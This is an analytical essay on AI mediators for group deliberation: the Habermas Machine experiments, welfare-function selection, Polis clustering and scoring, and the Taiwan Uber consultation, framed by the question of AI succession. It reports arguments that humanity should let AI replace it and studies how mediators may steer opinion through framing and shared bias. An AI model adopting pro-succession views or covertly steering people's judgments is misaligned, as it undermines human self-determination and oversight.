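# AI-mediated consensus experiments and what they show about mediators shaping value judgments

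## What an AI mediator does, and why succession raises the question

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps turn the views of a group's members into a group result. It may write a statement for them to share, choose among several statements, summarise what people submitted, or moderate their discussion. Since 2022 researchers have built a number of these systems and tested them with groups of people, on questions ranging from the voting age to the rules a chatbot should follow. A small but growing number of people are also asking whether AI systems should one day take humanity's place. If humanity used an AI mediator to help it decide, how much of the answer would come from the mediator? The experiments so far have dealt with much smaller questions, so any conclusion about succession drawn from them is an inference.

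### Succession and the long reflection

Succession means the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future. Derek Shiller gave an early academic argument for it in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the premise, which many people would accept, that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for later generations if they can do so without giving up much themselves. He adds that people will plausibly be able, before long, to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

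Others have reached similar views. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, suggested that AI agents might eventually assert their place as our "successors" and proposed that humans not resist their rise. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", which *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that such ideas have gradually gained momentum, and that some of their supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A critical essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, treats these ideas as an emerging ideology that eases people's distress about AI risk by presenting replacement as desirable,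 heroic or inevitable. A person can think succession both inevitable and dreadful, so a mediator that treated "will it happen?" and "should it happen?" as one question would muddle the verdict from the start.

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity secures its survival and works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020), excerpted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). It would follow what he calls existential security, where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). Its ultimate aim would be a final answer to which kind of future is best for humanity. Ord hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one. Failing that, he would take the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or, if they couldn't converge, the best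 conciliation between the remaining views. He guesses that this would be worth centuries or more. William MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, he wants to postpone irreversible changes for as long as possible, until morality has matured enough for people to be confident of their direction.

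Succession is a clear example of an irreversible step, so it seems a natural question for a long reflection, though it may not wait that long. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, records the objection that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open trade off against each other everywhere, which makes it artificial to plan for safety first and reflection second. A civilisation that hands AI systems much of the work of keeping it safe may have answered part of the succession question before anyone reflects on it.

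In an interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill also discusses the role of AI in such a period. He says it would be reckless for a society with obedient and very capable AI systems to simply tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have the systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people keep the judgment of right and wrong, or hand it over only gradually and over a very long time. This division of labour seems sensible, but a system that chooses which arguments people hear has some influence on their judgments, even if people cast every vote.

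### Why people propose AI help

Human deliberation is slow, expensive and limited to small groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a reform of the United States' rules for allocating donor kidneys that took 20 years. The organisers consulted the people affected over many rounds, and doctors and patient groups praised the outcome. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Even well-funded deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers a survey before and after reading balanced briefings and talking in small groups, include at most a few hundred people.

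The political scientist James Fishkin explains this difficulty with a general problem he calls a trilemma. A democratic process should have participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the matter through and weigh each other's reasons). Fishkin claims that a design which secures two of these tends to lose the third. Tessler and colleagues give the standard examples. A mass vote has participation and equality, but most voters never discuss the issue with anyone who disagrees. An open online forum can have participation and deliberation, but organised interests and people with time to spare crowd out everyone else. A deliberative poll has equality and deliberation, but includes only a tiny share of the public.

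AI might ease the trilemma by reducing the human work that deliberation requires. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that a language model could moderate exchanges among thousands of people at once, condense their contributions and prompt them to reflect. Adding a participant would then mostly take more computing. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* applies the same idea to the long reflection and supposes that, at some point, AI-assisted reflection might make more progress in a few years than humans alone could make in 1,000. If so, the centuries in Ord's guess would no longer be much of an obstacle, but AI systems would do most of the thinking that people then react to.

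Enríquez and colleagues insist that none of the three jobs they describe for AI requires it to make judgments on anyone's behalf. I doubt this is quite right for condensing, because whoever reduces ten thousand comments to a page has to decide which of them matter. They acknowledge that doing so without losing minority views is non-trivial.

### The steps of a mediated judgment

In any mediated judgment, people or machines set the question, collect opinions, propose candidates for the group's position, predict or count preferences among them, select a winner, present the result, and decide when to stop. A single AI system rarely does all of this. Tessler and colleagues, for instance, leave collecting opinions and running live conversation to other systems or to people.

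Suppose nine households share a courtyard that is now used entirely for parking. Some want a garden, tempers are short, and they ask an AI system to help.

The first step is to pose a question. "Should we give up our parking?" and "Should the children have somewhere to play?" are about the same stretch of asphalt, but people will answer them differently. Framing is the choice of wording, emphasis and comparison used to present a question or an option. It can also enter at any later step, because every option has to be worded too.

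Next the system collects opinions. It can ask each household to write a paragraph, which favours people who write easily, or to vote on ready-made statements, which leaves out any opinion the statements don't cover. The couple on night shifts may not reply.

The system uses this material to draft candidate statements, one of which becomes the group statement and is issued as the shared position. Suppose it drafts three: keep the parking, plant a garden, or split the courtyard evenly between the two. Parking cars there at night and letting children play there during the day might have pleased everybody, but the group cannot choose that option if it isn't among the candidates.

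The households could now rank the three candidates themselves. With thirty candidates that would be tedious, and a system can instead predict each household's ranking from what it wrote, as the Habermas Machine does. A bad prediction then works like a misread ballot. Suppose that the rankings, counted or predicted, come out like this:

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
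| 4 | Parking | Half and half | Garden |
| 3 | Garden | Half and half | Parking |
| 2 | Half and half | Garden | Parking |

The same nine rankings can produce three different results, depending on the selection rule, the procedure that picks the winner. If the option with the most first choices wins, parking wins with four. If the option with the fewest first choices is dropped and its ballots pass to their next choice, half and half goes out, its two households move to the garden, and the garden wins five to four. If the winner must beat each of the other options one to one, half and half wins, by five to four against parking and six to three against the garden.

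People who understand the rule can also vote strategically. Under the second rule, two of the parking households could pretend that half and half is their first choice. Parking would then drop out and half and half would beat the garden by six to three, a result all four parking households prefer to the garden. Tessler and colleagues warn that the mediator they study assumes people give sincere opinions, and that the effects of strategic behaviour are hard to predict because such systems are complex.

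Then the system has to tell the households what they decided. "The residents support sharing the courtyard" makes the question sound more settled than "five households prefer sharing to parking, and four do not," which suggests they need to keep talking. Somebody must also decide whether to hold a second round of criticism, which might turn up the day-and-night idea or might just wear down the people who object. A system that stops as soon as agreement looks high will report agreement more often than one that stops after a fixed number of rounds, even if the households' views are no closer.

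Each step is a point of control, where whoever runs the mediator can affect the result. Steering is a change in a group's result that the mediator causes, whether or not anyone intends it. A mediator that asks a loaded question is framing the issue, but it steers the group only if the question changes the result. Establishing steering requires comparing the result with what the group would have reached under another mediator or none. The nine households cannot make their courtyard decision twice from a fresh start, so researchers randomly assign many similar groups to different mediators and compare the average results.

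Steering need not be bad. A mediator that thought of the day-and-night arrangement would change the result, and probably to everyone's relief.

### What a good result could mean

Whether a change is an improvement depends on what one wants from the result, and the word "good" covers at least three things here.

People may endorse the statement. Endorsement is a participant's rating of how far they agree with a statement, and it is easy to collect, which helps explain its appeal as a target. But a vague statement can win endorsement without settling anything. All nine households would endorse "we want a courtyard that is safe and pleasant" and still not know where to put the cars. Tessler and colleagues worry that, in large groups, a system that aims only at endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content. People can also accept an outcome they disagree with because they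 think the process was fair, and a single rating of agreement may not distinguish this from agreement with the outcome itself.

Whether a result represents people fairly depends on how it relates to the opinions they gave. The statement "Four households want to keep the parking, three want a garden and two want to split the courtyard" represents the group very well, but as a proposal it satisfies no one. Fairness also needs a standard. A mediator could weight each view by the number of people who hold it, or give extra weight to a minority that stands to lose a great deal. Choosing between these is a value judgment that somebody builds into the mediator.

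Another standard is whether the result is correct. Suppose the fire brigade needs a clear lane through the courtyard and none of the nine households knows it. They might all endorse the half-and-half plan, and it might reflect their views faithfully, but it would still be a mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they originally designed their mediator to put aggregating opinions fairly ahead of evaluating their substance.

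A phone call to the fire brigade can settle the courtyard question, but no comparable check exists for succession. Philosophers disagree on whether such a question has a true answer at all, and on Ord's first fallback the right answer is whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. A mediator would be part of that process, so we couldn't say whether the answer was right without knowing which kinds of steering an ideal process allows. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and says that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that one exists. This treats agreement as evidence of truth, which is reasonable when people reach it more or less independently, but agreement is much weaker evidence if they all consulted the same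 mediator.

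## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes group statements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of language models that writes a short shared statement for a small group. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. The team tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups liked its statements and disagreed less after using it. In one experiment, the views of separate groups also moved in the same direction on several political questions, and the team concluded that bias in the machine did not cause this. That conclusion is important to anyone considering one mediator for a whole population, but the evidence for it is weaker than the article's summary suggests.

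### How the machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. The members of a group, about five people, never talk to each other. Each has five minutes to write a private paragraph on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" These paragraphs averaged 65 words and typically gave a position and a reason for it.

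A generative model turns the paragraphs into 16 candidate statements. The model is Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which the team trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality.

A smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters, then predicts how each member would rank the 16. The team calls it a personalised reward model. A reward model gives a text a number that estimates how much people would like it. This one takes a member's own paragraph as input along with the candidate, so the same candidate can score high for one member and low for another. The team trained it on the rankings of earlier participants, split into pairs: a person who wrote this opinion put statement a above statement b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability of such a preference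 depends only on the gap between the two scores, r_a and r_b:

P(a above b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If two statements have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring statement to about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that its scores assign high probability to the choices people actually made.

The Habermas Machine uses one reward model for everybody, and only the paragraph it receives differs from person to person. This avoids the objection in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) that training a reward model for every participant would not scale. Five people and 16 candidate statements require 80 scores, and a thousand people would require 16,000, which a computer can easily handle. The more serious problem is that a 65-word paragraph leaves a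 lot out, and the model has to fill the gaps from patterns in what other people liked.

The machine uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election under the Schulze method, a voting rule named after its inventor, Markus Schulze. Suppose there are only three candidate statements on the voting age: lower it for all elections, lower it for local elections only, or keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools. The reward model predicts these rankings:

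| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | All elections | Local only | Keep 18 |
| Beth | All elections | Local only | Keep 18 |
| Carl | Local only | Keep 18 | All elections |
| Dina | Local only | Keep 18 | All elections |
| Ewan | Keep 18 | Local only | All elections |

The Schulze method compares the candidates two at a time. "Local only" beats "all elections" three to two and "keep 18" four to one. A candidate that beats each of the others head-to-head always wins under this method, so the group gets the "local only" statement.

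But suppose Ewan argued only against lowering the voting age in his paragraph. He left out that he finds two different voting ages absurd and that, if the age must fall, he would rather it fell for every election. His real ranking is "keep 18", then "all elections", then "local only". With that ballot, "all elections" beats "local only" by three to two, "local only" still beats "keep 18" by four to one, and "keep 18" beats "all elections" by three to two, so every candidate now loses to another.

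In a circle like this, the Schulze method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest link. "Local only" beats "keep 18" with four votes, while the best chain in the other direction runs through "all elections" and has a strength of three, so "keep 18" is out. "All elections" beats "local only" directly with three votes. "Local only" has a chain back through "keep 18", with links of four and three, so its strength is also three. The two options therefore tie, and the winner has to be decided some other way. Because the reward model was wrong about one man's second choice, the method produced a clear winner instead of this tie.

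The Schulze method suits this machine because 16 drafts from one model are likely to include near copies. If members each named one favourite, three versions of the local-elections idea would split its supporters, and all three could lose to a less popular rival. The Schulze method is independent of clones, so near copies of a candidate don't split its vote.

The machine repeats this procedure several times and shows the group the winners. Members rate and rank them, and the Schulze method picks one using these real ballots. Each member then writes a private critique. The generative model drafts revisions from the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the simulated and real elections are repeated. Finally, members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round lasts about 15 minutes. Real ballots can correct the reward model's mistakes among the finalists,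 but they can't restore a draft that the simulated election eliminated.

### The 2022 forerunner

An earlier version picked its winner differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had Chinchilla draft 16 candidates and a reward model score them for each person. They then combined the scores with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns the satisfaction of individuals into one number for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, the group's number is

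W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. With α at 0, W is the plain average, which is the utilitarian choice. As α grows without limit, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member, and this version takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls. At α = 1 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean, known here as Bernoulli–Nash, takes its place.

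For example, four members might rate one statement 7 and the fifth might rate it 1, while all five would rate a second statement 5. The utilitarian function selects the first statement because its average rating is higher (5.8 against 5). The Rawlsian function selects the second because its lowest rating is higher (5 against 1). The geometric mean also selects the second (5 against 4.7).

So α should determine how much a lone dissenter counts, but Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the functions in a group's average rating or its lowest one. They note that statements chosen for the highest average already pleased the strongest dissenters more than statements from simpler systems did. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar for any function to pick a very different winner.

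The researchers also tested whether the statements depended on the particular group, since a model could win approval with agreeable platitudes. For some statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group, then asked everyone to rate the result. The members left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), while their ratings of quality hardly differed. So the model did use what people wrote, but this is not a large drop for people whose opinions were ignored entirely, perhaps because another member often held a similar view.

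On about 41% of the questions that initially divided a group, the forerunner found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The team still dropped welfare functions when it built the later machine. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that these functions assume one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, and that they may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid that assumption but discard information, because a ranking is the same whether a member mildly dislikes the last option or finds it intolerable.

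### What happened in small groups

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. In every round, the group saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, with no critiques or revisions. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

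The machine's lead over amateur writers was narrow. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people rated longer statements higher, but they still endorsed the machine's statements more after the team controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

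Critiques helped the AI write statements that group members preferred. In three further sets of groups (cohorts 1 to 3), members chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply preferred whatever they had just worked on, the team ran a separate experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements ignored them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

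The main evidence on convergence, a fall in disagreement within a group, comes from the same three cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. Before and after the session, each person rated a position such as "Taxes are too high". The team scored each group by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points, four to one scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. When one person changes sides and turns a three-to-two split into four to one, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in cohort 1 rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, with similar shifts in the other two cohorts.

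To test whether people only needed to see what others thought, the team had 75 more groups read and rate each other's opinions with no mediator. Their agreement did not change, which is good evidence that the mediated procedure did something that reading alone did not. The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure mattered, because the groups without a mediator also skipped the critiques.

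The groups with human mediators provide limited evidence here, since they skipped critiques too. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than anything specific to AI. That seems plausible, but members also read the machine's statement in those rounds, and rounds that a human won may differ from the rest. A cleaner test would give some groups only a human's statement and others only the machine's.

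Members reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. People may adopt a well-written statement they broadly agree with in place of their own wording without feeling that their view has changed.

The team also measured whose opinions the statements reflected. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They encoded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no, then scored every opinion and statement by where it fell on the line between the two. The scores for people's own opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings those people had given, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation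 in the ratings.

Minorities averaged 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, but the members themselves moved, on balance, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20 to 26%. Perhaps people concede more easily once a statement has acknowledged their objection, although the experiment didn't test this.

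The weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, and a particular minority may have had much less influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a mediator should guarantee minority influence in every possible deliberation. The Schulze method doesn't, because if three of five members prefer one candidate to each of the others, that candidate wins however strongly the other two object.

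### Nine questions in a virtual assembly

All of these groups came from a crowdsourcing website and discussed a wide range of questions. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the team recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that finds members for such assemblies. As a group, the participants matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Real citizens' assemblies normally include expert testimony and a fact-finding phase, but this one had neither.

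Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the team could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In an exploratory analysis, they found some evidence of this on five questions. The figures below are the shares of participants who supported each position.

| Position | Before | After | Evidence of a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (p < 0.001) |
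| Make it easier to enter the UK to seek asylum | 39% | 51% | Strong (p < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal (p < 0.05) |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance. The remaining topics of the nine were the retirement age and the value of the internet. With nine tests, about one marginal result could also be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for the results on prisons and asylum.

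These are large shifts for about 15 minutes on each question. On both asylum and national pride, a position with minority support gained a bare majority. A government that had used the assembly for advice would have heard a different answer at the end of the hour than at the beginning.

The team's interpretation is close to Habermas's hope that people who reason together freely will tend to agree. It has some merit. Many people have probably never read a stranger's best reason for sending fewer people to prison, and if the reason is good, it should persuade people in more than one group. The shifts also don't fit a simple political slant, because views on prisons, asylum, wages and net zero moved towards positions usually associated with the left, but views on national pride did not.

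On all five questions, people also moved towards agreeing with the position as the team had worded it. If each direction were a coin flip, all five would go the same way about one time in sixteen, so this is only suggestive. But it may be easier for a mediator looking for common ground to write "We believe the country should do more about this" than "We believe the country should leave this alone". People who have just endorsed a few statements may also be readier to agree with another. Researchers could test this by giving half the groups the opposite wording, such as "we should be sending more people to prison", and seeing whether they still end up wanting fewer prisoners.

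### Does the bias test clear the machine?

Language models can pick up political leanings from their training, and a shared leaning would push many groups the same way. To test for this, the team used the yes-to-no line to calculate, for each group and question, what fraction of the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups that saw more of these statements also had more members who moved towards agreeing.

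The estimated slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). According to the article's summary, the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI". The main text more cautiously describes the test as evidence against the claim that bias drove them.

The 95% interval around that estimate runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, which includes zero but also effects large enough to matter. If both quantities are proportions, the slope is the difference between a group that saw only statements on the "agree" side and a group that saw none. If every statement on the asylum question had leaned towards "agree" instead of half of them, the central estimate would predict about 5 or 6 percentage points of extra movement. The top of the interval would predict about 12, which is roughly the whole rise in support on asylum. How much of the movement bias could explain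 depends on how far the statements leaned on each question, but the interval alone can't rule out a substantial share.

The test is also poorly suited to finding a bias that every group shares, which is the kind to worry about when many groups use one mediator. It compares groups whose statements leaned more with groups whose statements leaned less. If the machine leaned the same way in every group on asylum, comparing those groups would not reveal the bias, even if it had moved them all. Only differences between the nine questions could then reveal it, and nine is a small sample.

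The score records only which side of the median a statement falls on, so a statement just past the median counts the same as one far beyond it. Framing affects the score only if it moves a statement across the median. Two statements might both support easier asylum, one by describing families who have fled a war and the other by pointing to unfilled jobs. They would get the same score, though they might persuade very different people. A mediator could also mention the danger refugees face in every statement and never mention the cost of housing them, and the test would not detect this as long as the statements stayed on the same side of the median.

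The line's scores explained 41% of the variation in people's ratings, so the line must sometimes put statements on the wrong side. Random errors of this kind tend to pull an estimated slope towards zero.

The null result makes it unlikely that, between the most extreme cases, much more than one extra member in four simply followed the machine to whichever side its statements took. A similar test in the earlier cohorts found no relationship between how many statements leaned towards the majority and how far members moved towards it. These results should lessen the worry that the Habermas Machine works as crude propaganda.

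The assembly's results don't show whether the machine's choice of arguments and wording moved the groups, or whether a modest lean did. Every group used the machine, and unmediated groups or groups with human mediators might have moved the same way on prisons. To separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of the mediator, someone would need to put the same nine questions to similar groups under different mediators.

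### A 2023 experiment with older models

The team collected its data between January and August 2023, and Chinchilla dates from 2022. Newer models write better and can take in far more text, but it isn't obvious how their results would differ. The team's machine did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent Google model. Tessler and colleagues put this down mainly to the reward model's training on people's preferences, and they expect a newer model with the same training to do better still.

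*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the machine with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and varied the number of candidate statements from one to 50. On a score that language models computed, where lower is better, one candidate got 15.54 and 50 candidates got 15.55, with no clear trend in between. This seems to conflict with the original finding that the simulated election did the most to win people's endorsement, because with one candidate there is nothing to vote on. But no people rated the rebuilt machine's statements in this test, and an automatic score may miss what they would have liked about them.

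Other researchers have reused the old data or studied related tasks. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses opinions people wrote in 2023 on 301 policy questions to study how vulnerable and robust language models are when they process such texts. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba propose agreements in discussions held in Greek, and found that the models approached the task differently. A result for Chinchilla may therefore not hold for its successors. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested even newer models with people, but as facilitators of live conversation. None of these four studies settles whether a current model would shift opinion in a representative assembly as the 2023 machine did, or in the same directions.

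### What the machine leaves out

In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the original machine had no special mechanism for making its candidates diverse, beyond preventing the generative model from offering exactly the same one twice. This weakens the 2024 article's claim to fairness, which rests partly on the equal weight of each vote in the simulated election. If all 16 candidates are versions of one compromise, giving the five members equal votes does little for a member who wanted something else. Diversity is also hard to measure, because the best statement may contain an idea that nobody in the group expressed.

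The team tested groups of five at most. In much larger groups, the statements may turn bland and become difficult to check. With a thousand paragraphs to compare against, it is hard even to tell whether the machine invented some of the opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose building large agreements up from small groups and letting people correct the votes predicted for them. Corrections would matter most for people whose preferences the reward model predicts badly. The researchers warn that these may include people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

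Bakker and colleagues had already raised the concern that a consensus text may not reflect everyone's view, and that somebody could present it as unanimous or use it to justify a course of action the group never approved. In the Habermas Machine experiments, every member rates every statement shown. Publishing these ratings with the final statement would prevent such misuse, but whoever publishes it has to choose to include them.

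Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, raises a more basic objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM. He asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine, and says this would not be deliberation. He sees deliberation as a social process that builds trust, empathy and respect, and thinks much of its value comes from the friction that the machine removes. He points out that the experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed, so it is unclear whether they came to understand their opponents better or only found wording they could all accept.

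According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a critic named Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. If Volpe is right, the Habermas Machine is misnamed, because it searches for the most agreeable text.

Tessler and colleagues respond to the substance of this objection in their 2026 paper. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A group statement can record where members agree and where they disagree, which gives them an agenda for the next discussion. Private mediation also frees people from the pressure to please others in the room. Empathy and trust, when they do develop, benefit the few who attend, while the decision may affect millions who did not. In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about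 other viewpoints.

This is a fair defence of the machine as a drafting tool. A group that needs a text, such as a committee negotiating a contract, may not care whether its members have come to like one another. But the defence does not address the gap Sætra identified, because people can learn what an opponent thinks without coming to respect them. Tessler and colleagues accept that whether an agreement needs such relationships to last is still an open empirical question.

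Sætra's other worry is that people who see the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. The outside judges did find its statements less likely than human mediators' statements to express the writer's own opinion. Participants reported almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against coercion, but only weak evidence against framing, which can change what people think without their feeling pushed.

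## Polis: mapping opinions and finding statements that opposed groups share

Polis is an open-source website that its developers began building in 2012. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, whereas the Habermas Machine writes the text that a group endorses. The Polis software finds groups of people who vote alike and ranks the statements those groups share. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the method uses only the votes, not the words of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without changes. But its formulas still determine which statements people see and which appear as common ground, and the organisers can influence both.

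### From votes to a map

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt from its organisers. Each participant sees one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to statements, but they can add new ones of up to 140 characters.

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times.

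With 100 statements, a person's votes are a point in 100 dimensions. The software uses principal components analysis to reduce these to two so that it can draw a map. The analysis first finds the direction along which voters differ most. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) gives the example of a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better pets. If people who think dogs are more loyal also tend to disagree that cats need less care, the first direction will run from cat lovers to dog lovers. The second direction captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Neither axis represents a single statement, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains.

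Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so without a correction, people who cast few votes would all end up near the centre. To correct for this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. Small and colleagues admit that this correction is somewhat ad hoc. Davide Grossi adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) that the designers of principal components analysis did not have yes-or-no data in mind.

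The k-means method then sorts the dots on the map into opinion groups, clusters of participants who voted alike. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns every dot to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that produces the most compact and best separated groups. It never tries one group, so it splits people into at least two even when their opinions are spread evenly along a single spectrum.

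### Scoring agreement across groups

For each group g and statement c, Polis estimates the share of members who agree:

P(g, c) = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they keep it moderate when only a few have. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The statement's group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates over all k groups:

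C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × … × P(gₖ, c)

Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 86.5% support overall but scores only about 0.10. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks far higher. The formula thus keeps a minority from being outvoted every time, provided the software identifies the minority as a group.

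The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. A lower score in a conversation with more groups therefore doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement.

Within one conversation, every statement has the same number of factors, so this shrinkage alone doesn't change the ranking. Splitting a group can change it, though. In this example, group A divides into two halves that vote exactly as the whole group did:

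| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Score with two groups | Score after A splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Second | 95% | 65% | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Nobody has changed a vote, but the second statement now ranks above the first, because the formula counts A's opinion twice and B's once.

Real groupings are unstable enough for this to matter. Gelauff collected the records of 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis reported two groups in about three quarters of them. Gelauff then recomputed the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42, usually a higher one. The numbers differ because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the last, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better.

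### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

The best-known Polis conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015. After the Sunflower Movement challenged the government's paternalistic decision-making, officials and a community of civic hackers called g0v built vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on digital issues. One of its first big subjects was UberX, which let drivers carry paying passengers in their private cars.

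The prompt asked whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng, who studied the conversation day by day in *Sorting a Public?*, point out that such a question invites a yes or a no. The organisers asked people on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), to begin each statement with "I feel". They added that the system was meant to find different groups and their shared opinions, not to count heads.

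The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach people of both genders across the country. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. The participants chose to take part, so the voting percentages don't measure opinion in Taiwan as a whole.

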